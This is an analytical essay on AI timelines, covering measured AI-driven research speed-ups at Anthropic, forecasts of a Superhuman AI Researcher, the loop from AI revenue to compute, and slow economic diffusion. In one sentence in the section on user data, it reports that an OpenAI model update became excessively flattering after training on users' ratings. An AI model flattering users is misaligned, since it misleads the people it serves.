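Anthropic staff have reported rapidly growing productivity gains from AI. In August 2025, the company surveyed 132 engineers and interviewed 53 people. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that they could fully hand over up to 20% of their tasks, mostly tedious ones. In April 2026, the average reported productivity uplift was fourfold. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, staff using the best internal model estimated their productivity at about 12 times what it would have been without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

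The October figure came partly from informal Slack polls, which METR called very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Respondents answered with little effort, and individual gains don't add up to an equal gain for the company. In a May review, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, how it framed the questions, and how finely it divided the answers.

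Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, so the figure is hard to check from outside. Even if Claude did that 26% without taking up any human time, research and development would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74), assuming everything else continued at its old pace. A larger speed-up would require AI to help with the remaining 74%.

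OpenAI's 46% success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doesn't translate directly into time saved, because people also have to check the results. Suppose a three-hour task takes half an hour to explain and check, and a person redoes every failure from scratch. The average time per task is then 0.5 + 0.54 × 3, or about 2.1 hours, so the work goes only 1.4 times as fast. If the agents never failed, it would go six times as fast. A steady rise in success rates can therefore produce small gains at first and much larger ones later.

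### Two years of progress in one

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies much less on what staff think about their own speed. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score of model ability. Since October 2025, this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimates that progress on well-specified tasks is roughly twice as fast as it was, though the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

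Including three unreleased models strengthened METR's evidence for a speed-up. In the spring, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell whether progress was accelerating. Todd thought AI was making researchers more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. Mythos was a single data point, and an unusually large training run might have explained it. METR had several more models to analyze, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up.

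METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted. The 80% is much harder to check than the speed-up, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it's hard to tell exactly how much. He defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could help others go faster too.

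METR also gives reasons why its estimate may be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to grade, and Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned messier work may not have sped up as much. Growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make recent growth look faster. Epoch AI attributed the acceleration it found in April to reasoning models. But METR's comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, includes the first of those models, so their arrival alone can't explain a second change of pace, although later improvements in training them might.

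If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is much less than the 12-fold gain staff reported, but the 1.7 includes progress from compute, and AI doesn't make new chips arrive any sooner. If compute and algorithms each contribute half of normal progress, algorithms have to improve 2.4 times as fast for the total to be 1.7. Staff would have to speed up by even more, because much of their research depends on experiments.

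The finding surprised people who study the question professionally. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only a 1.15- to 1.3-fold speed-up this year. The AI Futures Model had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three.

Five days after the report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* and switched to a more demanding milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. AI reaches this milestone roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers working without AI. All of the forecasters now think this will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance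 that AI able to do all white-collar work, which would meet most definitions of AGI, will exist before 2028.

| Method in the November update | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff-reported uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for automated work | Late 2027 |
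| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The earliest date is the least trustworthy because it comes from keeping only the model runs that match a surprising observation, which selects the parameter values that produce the fastest progress. If the observation was surprising because the model's structure is wrong, the selected runs will be wrong too. Requiring the runs to also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 moved the date later. The other methods depend heavily on data from one company and extrapolate from about a year of unusual growth. Most of them also ignore any further acceleration from automation.

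Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Naam is more doubtful because agents do poorly on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google, and notes that Anthropic hasn't released equally detailed data. The largest measured speed-up comes from Anthropic, but outsiders can examine its daily use of AI less than they can at OpenAI or Google.

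### Faster researchers with the same chips

An AI that writes code instantly still has to wait for experiments to finish. If experiments take half of a project's time, eliminating all the other work only doubles the project's speed. If compute is the only limit on research, as in the model by Whitfill and colleagues, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would not speed it up.

Forecasters who expect a strong loop reply that better researchers need less compute for the same discovery, because they can try ideas on smaller models, find bugs before a long run and stop unpromising runs early. *AI 2027*, an article about the scenario on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that because about half of the progress since 2020 came from better algorithms, making algorithms improve ten times as fast would make overall progress five times as fast, even if compute stopped growing. The arithmetic is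 sound, but it assumes the tenfold speedup, and forecasters disagree about whether AI could achieve that with a fixed number of chips.

METR found no evidence of a serious bottleneck in compute, data or algorithms over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. The assessment also doesn't cover most of the period to 2030. The largest training runs need a growing share of chips, which could leave fewer for experiments.

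Training also takes time, and a better algorithm can't speed up research until someone has trained a model with it. The AI Futures Project left out this delay until August, and including it slowed the later stages of the forecast. Halstead also allows for steps that the forecasting model may have missed. In a quarter of his simulations, he requires at least six months between the Automated Coder and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything.

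### Choosing what to study

Researchers call the ability to choose promising experiments and interpret their results "taste". It matters more when chips are scarce, because an AI with poor taste could write excellent code and still waste computing time. In their median estimates, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the value of the best researchers' taste at about four times that of a typical researcher's.

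Baig, Joren and Benton tested one form of this ability in *TASTE* (August 2026). They showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, while guessing would give 50% and people would score an estimated 77%. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* and found that two newer models scored near chance and a third below it.

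With only 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so even the best model may have done little better than guessing. The lower scores of the newer models don't prove that judgement has got worse. The gap between models and people is harder to explain by chance. The newer models also showed no clear improvement, which is surprising given how much better they are at code and mathematics.

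According to Halstead, however, early results from another research group, P-Zero Research, put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts in research taste, and these results led Lifland to raise his estimate of how fast AI's taste improves. P-Zero's tasks have answers that a researcher can verify, whereas TASTE depends on experts' opinions about which proposal is better. AI could therefore become very good at choosing among small experiments with measurable results while remaining a poor judge of which research programme to fund.

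That would still speed up a large part of AI development, since many improvements to training come from small experiments. But people would still have to make the decisions that commit months of computing time, and the loop's speed would depend on how fast they could make them. Anthropic's research still works largely this way. Its staff told METR that AI mostly assists them and rarely makes fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that such contributions would soon play a larger role.

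## How wide use of AI pays for stronger models

Better algorithms can get more out of a fixed number of chips, but the largest training runs still need new chips, which someone has to pay for. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI earns more revenue, which buys more compute, which produces better AI. If this loop runs fast enough, wide adoption will make AGI arrive sooner.

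The economic model *GATE* (2025) describes a broader version of the loop. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* explains that in the model, investment buys computing power, which allows AI to automate more tasks. Automation makes the whole economy grow faster, and part of the extra output goes back into AI. With its median settings, the model gives AGI in 2034, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Growth in the wider economy can't add much until AI has automated a lot of work, so the narrower loop through AI companies' revenue matters more for a 2030 date.

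### From a paying customer to the next model

Wide use of AI brings in revenue within months. Anthropic released its coding tool Claude Code to the general public in May 2025. By February 2026, customers were paying for it at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Could Steal SpaceX's IPO Crown*.

Investors can fund a company ahead of its revenue because they pay for what they expect it to earn. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and raised about three times as much from investors in November. A successful or disappointing model can therefore change a company's building plans long before its customers have paid for the buildings.

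Turning capital into computing power takes much longer. A large data centre takes two years to build, training takes up to nine months, and raising the money and releasing the model take a few more months, so one full turn of the loop takes about three years. Money that a customer pays in December 2026 can help pay for chips for a model that comes out around the end of 2029. A second full turn can't finish before the end of 2030, and revenue that first appears in 2029 will come too late to fund computing power for a model released by then.

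Companies can save time by renting chips that already exist. Anthropic leases computing power from SpaceX under a contract that runs through 2029. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that the contract allows cancellation from 2027 with 90 days' notice. Renting doesn't increase the world's supply of chips, but it can bring AGI forward if it moves chips from a company that is behind to one that is ahead.

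### The money in late 2026

AI companies usually report annualised revenue, which extrapolates recent sales to a full year. The researchers You and Bye estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined figure tripled in 2024 and grew more than fourfold in 2025. It then rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. Technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely even double it in a year.

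Anthropic's revenue rose from $11 billion in the second quarter to $17 billion in the third, according to its share offering filing, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. These figures are firmer than those for OpenAI, which come from unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. Hindustan Times carried the Journal's report as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

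| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Latest revenue, as a yearly rate | $68 billion (third quarter × 4) | $50 billion (end of November) |
| Recent change | Up about 50% on the previous quarter | Flat for two months |
| Commitments, mostly for computing | About $901 billion | About $750 billion by the end of the decade |
| Cash and similar assets | About $132 billion in June, before the share offering | More than $130 billion at the end of September |

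The two revenue figures aren't directly comparable. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Anthropic counts the full price, while OpenAI counts only its own share of sales made through cloud providers. *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026), a Reuters story in Business Standard, reports that OpenAI first told investors its annualised revenue for September was approaching $70 billion and later told others it was almost $50 billion. The first figure was higher mainly because of an attempt to match Anthropic's method. By that method, the two companies' revenue was roughly level in the third quarter.

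Anthropic's initial public offering in November was the largest on record. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026), investors bought $81.3 billion of shares, including about $2 billion from existing shareholders. Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion at the same price, and Google and Nvidia accounted for $10 billion each. Anthropic expects to receive $104.8 billion after fees.

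Those seven companies all sell chips or cloud computing, so part of the money they invest may come back to them as orders. This helps the loop while demand is rising. If demand fell, the suppliers would both lose sales and have less to invest in their customers. Some of the $26 billion wasn't new money, since Google and AMD were partly meeting earlier promises.

Larger companies with other businesses build most of the data centres. Fortune reported in October that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together that is as much as $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025 by Tom's Hardware's count, though it includes some spending unrelated to AI. According to The Next Web, building data centres has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning their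 operations bring in less cash than they invest. They can borrow the difference, but further growth then depends on lenders and shareholders as well as sales.

### Chips for customers or for training

A chip can't train the next model while it is answering a customer's request. In early 2026, a commenter on the forum post *Here's an argument for short timelines that I take seriously* argued that Anthropic had raised its revenue largely by giving customers a bigger share of its computing power, and that it couldn't keep doing so because its total computing power would only about triple in the following year.

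For example, suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power and uses 20 for customers and 80 for training and research. A year later it has 300 units. If revenue has grown tenfold and each unit earns the same as before, serving customers takes 200 units. That leaves 100 for training and research, only a quarter more than before. The following year the total reaches 900 units, but another tenfold rise in revenue would require 2,000 for customers alone. To serve them with all 900 units, the developer would have to earn more than twice as much from each unit, by raising prices or using less computing per request, and it would have nothing left for training and research.

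The amount of training that revenue can fund depends on gross margin, the share left after the cost of serving customers. Asianet Newsable reported that Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, estimated Anthropic's gross margin at 44% in September and thought the company would need about 70% to sustain its long-term commitments. On annual revenue of $100 billion, the difference would be $26 billion.

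If AGI is expected in 2028, using chips to serve customers in 2027 instead of to develop models may matter more than the revenue those chips earn, because data centers funded by that revenue won't open in time. The revenue probably matters more if AGI is expected at the end of 2030.

### Data from users and pressure from rivals

Wide use also gives developers training data. People rate answers, rephrase requests that failed, and accept or reject an agent's code, and developers can train the next version on these signals. This can take only weeks because it requires no construction. But ratings are an unreliable measure of ability. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model excessively flattering. The company said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

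The most useful training signals may come from long projects inside companies, but companies are careful with their data. After many business customers objected, Anthropic, which gets 80% of its revenue from businesses, recently dropped a rule that it would keep their data for 30 days. The rule concerned monitoring rather than training, but businesses that dislike one use will probably dislike the other. Developers don't publish how much they gain from users' data, so any estimate of how many months it saves would be a guess.

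Competition makes AI companies spend more, because a company that holds back risks losing customers. Anthropic's annualised revenue went from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to a reported $65 billion in July 2026, and OpenAI has spent much of this year trying to catch up in coding and office work. But competition also lowers prices, which leaves less money for training unless use grows enough to make up for it. Both companies have made some of their models cheaper, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target*.

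Competition also splits the available chips among companies that train similar models. One reader commenting on *Here's an argument for short timelines that I take seriously* noted that OpenAI could earn huge sums by selling its computing power to Anthropic if Anthropic's revenue kept growing tenfold a year. The extra spending that competition brings probably outweighs the loss from splitting the chips, but nobody has measured the net effect.

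### Dating the Automated Coder from revenue

The AI Futures Project uses revenue as a measure of how capable AI is. In August it became one of the group's three methods for dating the Automated Coder, the AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. The method ties the leading developer's annualised revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI):

revenue = revenue today × 10^((ECI − ECI today) / 15)

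So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index. The index rises by about 15 points a year, so that means tenfold growth a year, which matches Anthropic's record. The forecasters expect this to slow soon, and their median estimate of current growth is five to seven times a year. At that rate, if the index keeps its pace, revenue would take about 18 to 21 points to grow tenfold. Tying revenue to the index instead of the calendar lets them account for slower data centre construction, or for faster progress from AI that does research.

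They then have to guess how much the leading developer will be earning when it builds an Automated Coder, because they can't get that number from the past relationship between revenue and the index. Kokotajlo's three methods gave similar dates, and his overall median was November 2027. That date implies revenue of roughly $500 billion to $800 billion, assuming Anthropic's revenue grows five to seven times a year from $65 billion at the end of July 2026. The figure would be higher if automation sped up progress before then.

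For any other level, the date follows from:

months needed = 12 × log(revenue at the milestone / revenue today) / log(yearly growth factor)

| Leading developer's revenue at the milestone | Growth of 7× a year | 5× a year | 3× a year | 2× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | May 2027 | July 2027 | December 2027 | October 2028 |
| $1 trillion | December 2027 | April 2028 | January 2029 | July 2030 |
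| $3 trillion | July 2028 | December 2028 | January 2030 | February 2032 |

At the forecasters' growth rates, a tenfold error in the revenue level moves the date by only 14 to 17 months. If revenue doubles each year instead, the same error moves it by more than three years.

Anthropic's revenue growth may already have fallen below the range of five to seven times a year. Growth within that range since July would bring annualised revenue to between $127 billion and $146 billion by the end of 2026. Business Standard reported that Reuters' sources expected $100 billion, which implies growth of a little under threefold a year since July. Five months is a short period, and $100 billion would still be about 11 times the figure from the end of 2025. But if growth stays near threefold a year, annualised revenue would reach $1 trillion in early 2029 instead of early 2028.

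The method also leaves out much of what determines revenue, as its authors acknowledge. A company can earn more without improving its models, by raising its margins or giving customers a larger share of its chips. It can also take customers from a rival. Some of Anthropic's growth came from overtaking OpenAI, so their combined revenue is a better guide to demand for advanced AI.

### Revenue as a sign that AGI is near

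*Here's an argument for short timelines that I take seriously* makes a bolder extrapolation, starting from Anthropic's revenue, which reached about $10 billion at the end of 2025 after growing tenfold a year for three years. Its author expects the leading company's annual revenue to be between $100 billion and $10 trillion when AGI arrives. If the trend held, AGI would arrive between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028, but the author doubts that growth will stay so fast. The author also uses a looser definition of AGI than most, counting AI as AGI once AI research would slow down more without the AI than without the people.

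One reader compared this extrapolation to predicting that a puppy will become a giant because it has doubled in size in a few weeks. Revenue of $10 trillion probably requires AGI, so someone who thinks AGI is 20 years away will expect the revenue trend to break, and extrapolating it gives them no new reason to change their mind. This objection seems right about future revenue. But the revenue that companies have already earned is evidence, and growth on this scale surprised even people who follow the industry closely.

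Another reader noted that Walmart earns about $700 billion a year and is nowhere near AGI. A defender of the argument, replying to similar doubts, conceded that AI not much better than today's might earn $10 trillion after another decade of spreading through the economy, but thought this very unlikely by 2029. On this view, businesses wouldn't have time by then to build products around a weaker AI and reorganise their work, so the speed of revenue growth matters more than the amount.

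You and Bye distinguish between revenue growth from better models and revenue growth from wider use of existing ones. ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised OpenAI's revenue more than tenfold in 2023, and revenue then tripled in 2024. Coding agents may have produced a similar burst in 2026. If each new ability starts its own wave of adoption, revenue can keep growing quickly for as long as models keep improving. If people are mostly catching up with what AI can already do, growth will slow as the market fills up.

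AI developers can buy as many chips with a dollar earned from wider use of old abilities as with a dollar earned from new ones. A company that starts paying for a two-year-old feature helps fund the next training run, but its payment isn't evidence that models have improved. A forecaster who counts the same revenue both as money for future chips and as evidence of present ability can easily make AGI look closer than it is.

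### Where the money could stop

OpenAI's sales this autumn show how quickly the loop can weaken. They surged after the company released GPT-6 in September, then stopped growing, largely because customers were unimpressed by GPT-6.2. November's annualised revenue was nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter. Hindustan Times also reports that advertising in ChatGPT, which began this year, has reached $3 billion a year. The two flat months matter more than they usually would because OpenAI's $750 billion of commitments, spread evenly over the four years to the end of 2030, would cost almost four times its present revenue each year. Still, a brief slowdown at one company could simply mean that customers preferred a rival's product.

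Shares in SoftBank, an investor in OpenAI, fell by as much as 10% after the news about OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI is also now seeking to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from an earlier target of $30 billion or more at $1.4 trillion, according to The Business Times.

About $71 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the 12 months after September, roughly a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Muppidi and Hirsch report that five customers supply about a quarter of its revenue and that many customers can cut their spending at any time. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* adds that some investors worry about cheaper open-source rivals. Anthropic can't cancel all of its computing contracts, so if revenue fell, its finances would suffer well before it had fewer chips to use.

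How much a funding halt would delay a 2030 date depends mostly on what happens to data centres already under construction. If new outside funding stopped at the start of 2027 but builders finished their current projects, computing power would keep growing for about two years and progress would slow from 2029. If they abandoned the projects, progress would slow at once. In the table, the earlier date in each range assumes that progress after the slowdown runs at half its present pace. The later date assumes 37% of the present pace, which is the result if computing power grows by 50% a year instead of tripling.

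| AGI date with normal funding | Date if builders finish current projects | Date if they abandon them |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 to mid-2032 |
| End of 2030 | End of 2032 to mid-2034 | End of 2034 to late 2037 |

These estimates are rough because they assume progress depends on computing power. The delays would be shorter if AI could find better algorithms using existing chips, and longer if companies stopped buying chips.

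In a forum discussion, *Comments on AI 2027*, a critic of the scenario wrote that if superhuman coding arrived in 2028 instead of 2027, some plausible financial models would put AGI in the mid-2030s or later. One of the scenario's forecasters doubted that investment would fall so steeply, because AI that was close to AGI would earn more and keep investors interested. That is a good reply if investors are reacting to how well AI works, but it is weaker if the money disappears for some other reason, such as a banking crisis, since even a very promising developer could then struggle to borrow.

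The chips would still exist after a crash, and a surviving company could buy or rent them cheaply from companies that failed. If two equally large developers combined their computing power, they would have twice as much as either had alone, which equals about five months of growth in training compute at the present rate of fivefold a year.

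## How fast capable AI changes the economy

Adoption helps pay for stronger models, and it also affects how long society takes to change once AI has an ability. Sarma and colleagues warn against confusing capability, deployment and societal transformation, because the gaps between them can be long. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. A similar lag after AGI in 2030 would put the main economic effects between 2050 and 2070. But software can spread much faster than electric motors, because a developer can offer a new model to every customer on the same day.

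AI researchers usually forecast the first stage, and economists forecast the third. Goldman Sachs economists, for example, assume that AI will eventually raise productivity in rich countries by 15%, and one of them expects the transition to take ten years, according to IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026). Forecasts of deployment are rarer. In one, 28.2% of US businesses expect to be using AI within six months, according to UA.News' *Банк Goldman Sachs оцінив перевищення тренду зайнятості на дата-центрах у 319 тис* (2026).

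| Forecast | What has to happen | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, survey by Grace and colleagues: 50% by 2047 | Machines could do every task, whether or not anyone uses them | Capability |
| AI Futures Project: Superhuman AI Researcher, probably in 2027 | One company has such a system | Capability |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel: AGI by 2050, if before 2100 | AI that beats top professionals is on sale, at up to five times the cost of a person | Between capability and deployment |
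| US businesses: 28.2% within six months | A business uses AI for anything | Deployment |
| Same expert panel: 70% chance by 2040 | AI has at least as much impact as electricity | Societal transformation |
| Goldman Sachs: 15% over about ten years | Workers produce more per hour | Societal transformation |

Under the panel's limit on cost, AGI could exist without changing the economy much at first, because few employers would replace an accountant with a system that costs five times as much. If running costs fell threefold a year, the system would cost the same as the accountant after about a year and a half.

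### How many businesses and workers use AI

IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) includes the latest Census Bureau figure for businesses, and Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers employees. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people for the consulting firm McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*.

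| Who answered | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses, Census Bureau, reported December 2026 | Did this business use AI in any of its functions in the past two weeks? | 25% yes |
| US employees, Gallup, August 2026 | How often do you use AI at work? | 53% at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, 16% daily |
| Staff at all levels, Tinkoff and colleagues, May–June 2026 | Has AI contributed to your organisation's operating profit? | 37% yes, about the same as in 2025 |
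| Executives, Yotzov and colleagues, November 2025–January 2026 | Has AI affected productivity at your firm in the past three years? | About 90% no |

The estimates that a quarter of businesses and half of employees use AI can both be right. The Census Bureau counts a business with three employees and one with 100,000 equally, and firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of US firms but employ only about 27% of workers (Allen, 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*). Large firms are more likely to use AI. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculated from the bureau's data that by early October 2026, 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21% of those with five to nine.

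Firm size explains only part of the gap between surveys of AI use. In late 2025, executives' answers to a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta implied that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that used AI, compared with the Census Bureau's 18%. When *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney et al., 2026) weighted the Census answers by employment, the figure rose only to 32%. Most of the gap must therefore come from something else, such as who answers and what they count as using AI, although Allen thinks the sampling of firms of different sizes probably accounts for a considerable share.

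Survey wording greatly affects measured AI adoption. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses only about AI used "in producing goods or services", which left out marketing and accounting. When it began asking about any business function, the share of businesses reporting AI use rose from about 10% to 17% almost at once, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). On 19 October 2026, because of an executive order, the bureau began asking whether businesses use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. Nobody yet knows whether the new name affects the answers.

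The old question also misled observers about the trend. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening*, which covered Census results released in November 2025, used results from that question as part of its evidence that business adoption had stalled. Since the end of 2025, the share of businesses using AI has risen from about 18% to 25%. If it keeps rising by seven percentage points a year, just over half of US businesses will use AI at the end of 2030. This estimate may be too low, because adoption often speeds up before it levels off.

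Workers are using AI more often, too. Between spring 2025 and August 2026, the share who use it at least a few times a year rose from 40% to 53%. Daily use doubled over the same period, from the 8% that Kemp (2025) reported in *AI Use at Work Rises*. Five out of six employees still don't use AI every day.

### Comparison with the personal computer and the internet

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, compares the adoption of AI with that of earlier technologies, measuring each from the launch of its first mass-market product. It counts generative AI from the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the personal computer from the launch of the IBM PC in 1981. In August 2024, nearly 40% of American adults under 65 used generative AI. The Harvard Gazette (2024) reports comparable figures of 20% for the internet after two years and 20% for PCs after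 three, the earliest point with data.

AI's lead over PCs is much smaller at work. NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* reports that 28% of workers used it for their jobs after two years, compared with 25% for PCs after three. A PC also cost more than a thousand dollars, while anyone with a phone could try ChatGPT for free, so the number of people who try AI is a poor measure of how much they gain from it.

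The PC also shows that productivity gains can take many years to appear. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and US productivity growth didn't pick up until the mid-1990s, about 14 years after the IBM PC was released. The same delay after ChatGPT's release would end around 2036.

### Why so little of it shows up in output

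The number of AI users has grown rapidly, but output depends on how much of their work AI speeds up. Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated in late 2024 that workers used generative AI in 1% to 7% of all working hours, and that it saved them time equal to 1.4% of all hours. Even if they had spent every saved minute on equally productive work, output would have risen by only about 1.4%. In practice, some people use the time for a break, and others finish a report sooner but wait just as long for a manager to approve it.

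Executives have reported little effect from AI so far. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 69% of firms used AI, but its average effect on sales per employee over three years was only 0.29%, according to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026). Executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% in total over the next three years, though 60% of firms expected no effect. These answers have two weaknesses. The executives used AI for only about an hour and a half a week, so they may not have seen what their staff could do with it. The survey also ended in January 2026, only weeks after coding agents became reliable.

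McKinsey's more recent survey also found a gap between the gains to workers and the gains to companies. Of those who use AI in their jobs, 80% said it had made them more productive. The share who saw any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%, even though more organisations had moved beyond trials.

Profit is an imperfect test of productivity, because competition can force a company to pass its savings on to customers. The 37% also doesn't measure whether the effect grew at companies that already had one. But the share of respondents who credited AI with at least 5% of profit and called its impact significant also stayed flat, at about 6%. And in METR's first trial, developers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, so the 80% may partly reflect wishful thinking.

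AI hasn't reduced employment as quickly as managers expected either. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026) reports that 32% of respondents in 2025 thought AI would shrink their organisation's workforce within a year, but only 14% said a year later that it had. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI slows US job growth by about 16,000 jobs a month, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026). Over a year that comes to roughly 0.1% of all US jobs. The effect is larger in some fields, and hiring has weakened in software publishing, advertising and call centres.

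AI has affected economic growth more visibly through construction. US investment in AI equipment is now $697 billion a year above its 2022 level, or 2.1% of GDP. This spending would count towards GDP even if the chips sat idle, so it isn't evidence that AI has made anyone more productive.

Goldman Sachs expects a productivity gain that would be large by ordinary standards. It amounts to 15% over ten years, or about 1.4% a year, compared with normal US productivity growth of 1.5% to 2% a year. But forecasters often use "transformative AI" to mean AI that makes the economy grow ten times as fast as before. A world economy that grows by 3% a year would then grow by 30%, enough to double output in less than three years. A forecaster who expects transformative AI by 2030 therefore expects a far larger change than Goldman Sachs does by the late 2030s.

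### The case that transformation takes decades

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the best-known argument for a slow transformation. They accept that AI may eventually matter as much as electricity, but expect its economic effects to take decades. They distinguish invention, which produces new methods and models; innovation, which turns these into products; and diffusion, in which people and organisations adopt the products and change how they work.

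Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, applies these stages to law. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms take up the tool. A developer can train the model in months and build the tool in a few more. The firm then has to learn which questions the tool gets wrong and decide who checks its answers. It also needs new ways to bill for work that used to take ten hours and to train junior lawyers who no longer do that work. A better model helps with the first problem but does little for the rest.

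Electricity spread through factories in much the same way. The economic historian Paul David described how early adopters replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. They gained little until they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Good motors had been on sale for years by then, but replacing old buildings and learning to use new ones took decades.

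Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can cause serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Hospitals therefore have good reason to test new tools slowly, even those that do well on benchmarks.

Current surveys fit this account well. Among US firms that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions. Gallup found in May 2026 that 65% of employees at organisations that use AI thought it had made them more productive, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there.

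However, these results can't settle the matter, because optimists would also expect weak early effects. Companies first spend time and money on training and reorganisation, which can hold productivity down, and the gains come later. Economists call this pattern a productivity J-curve. Sarma and colleagues note that electricity also looked disappointing for decades.

### AI that joins a company like a new employee

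The main reason to doubt that the old delays will recur is that a sufficiently capable AI could help people redesign a factory, which electric motors couldn't do. A company can hire an accountant without rebuilding its office. It gives the new employee a password and some instructions, and the accountant asks questions and learns how the company works. Sarma and colleagues describe the view that advanced AI could fit into organisations in the same way and remove many of the obstacles to its own adoption.

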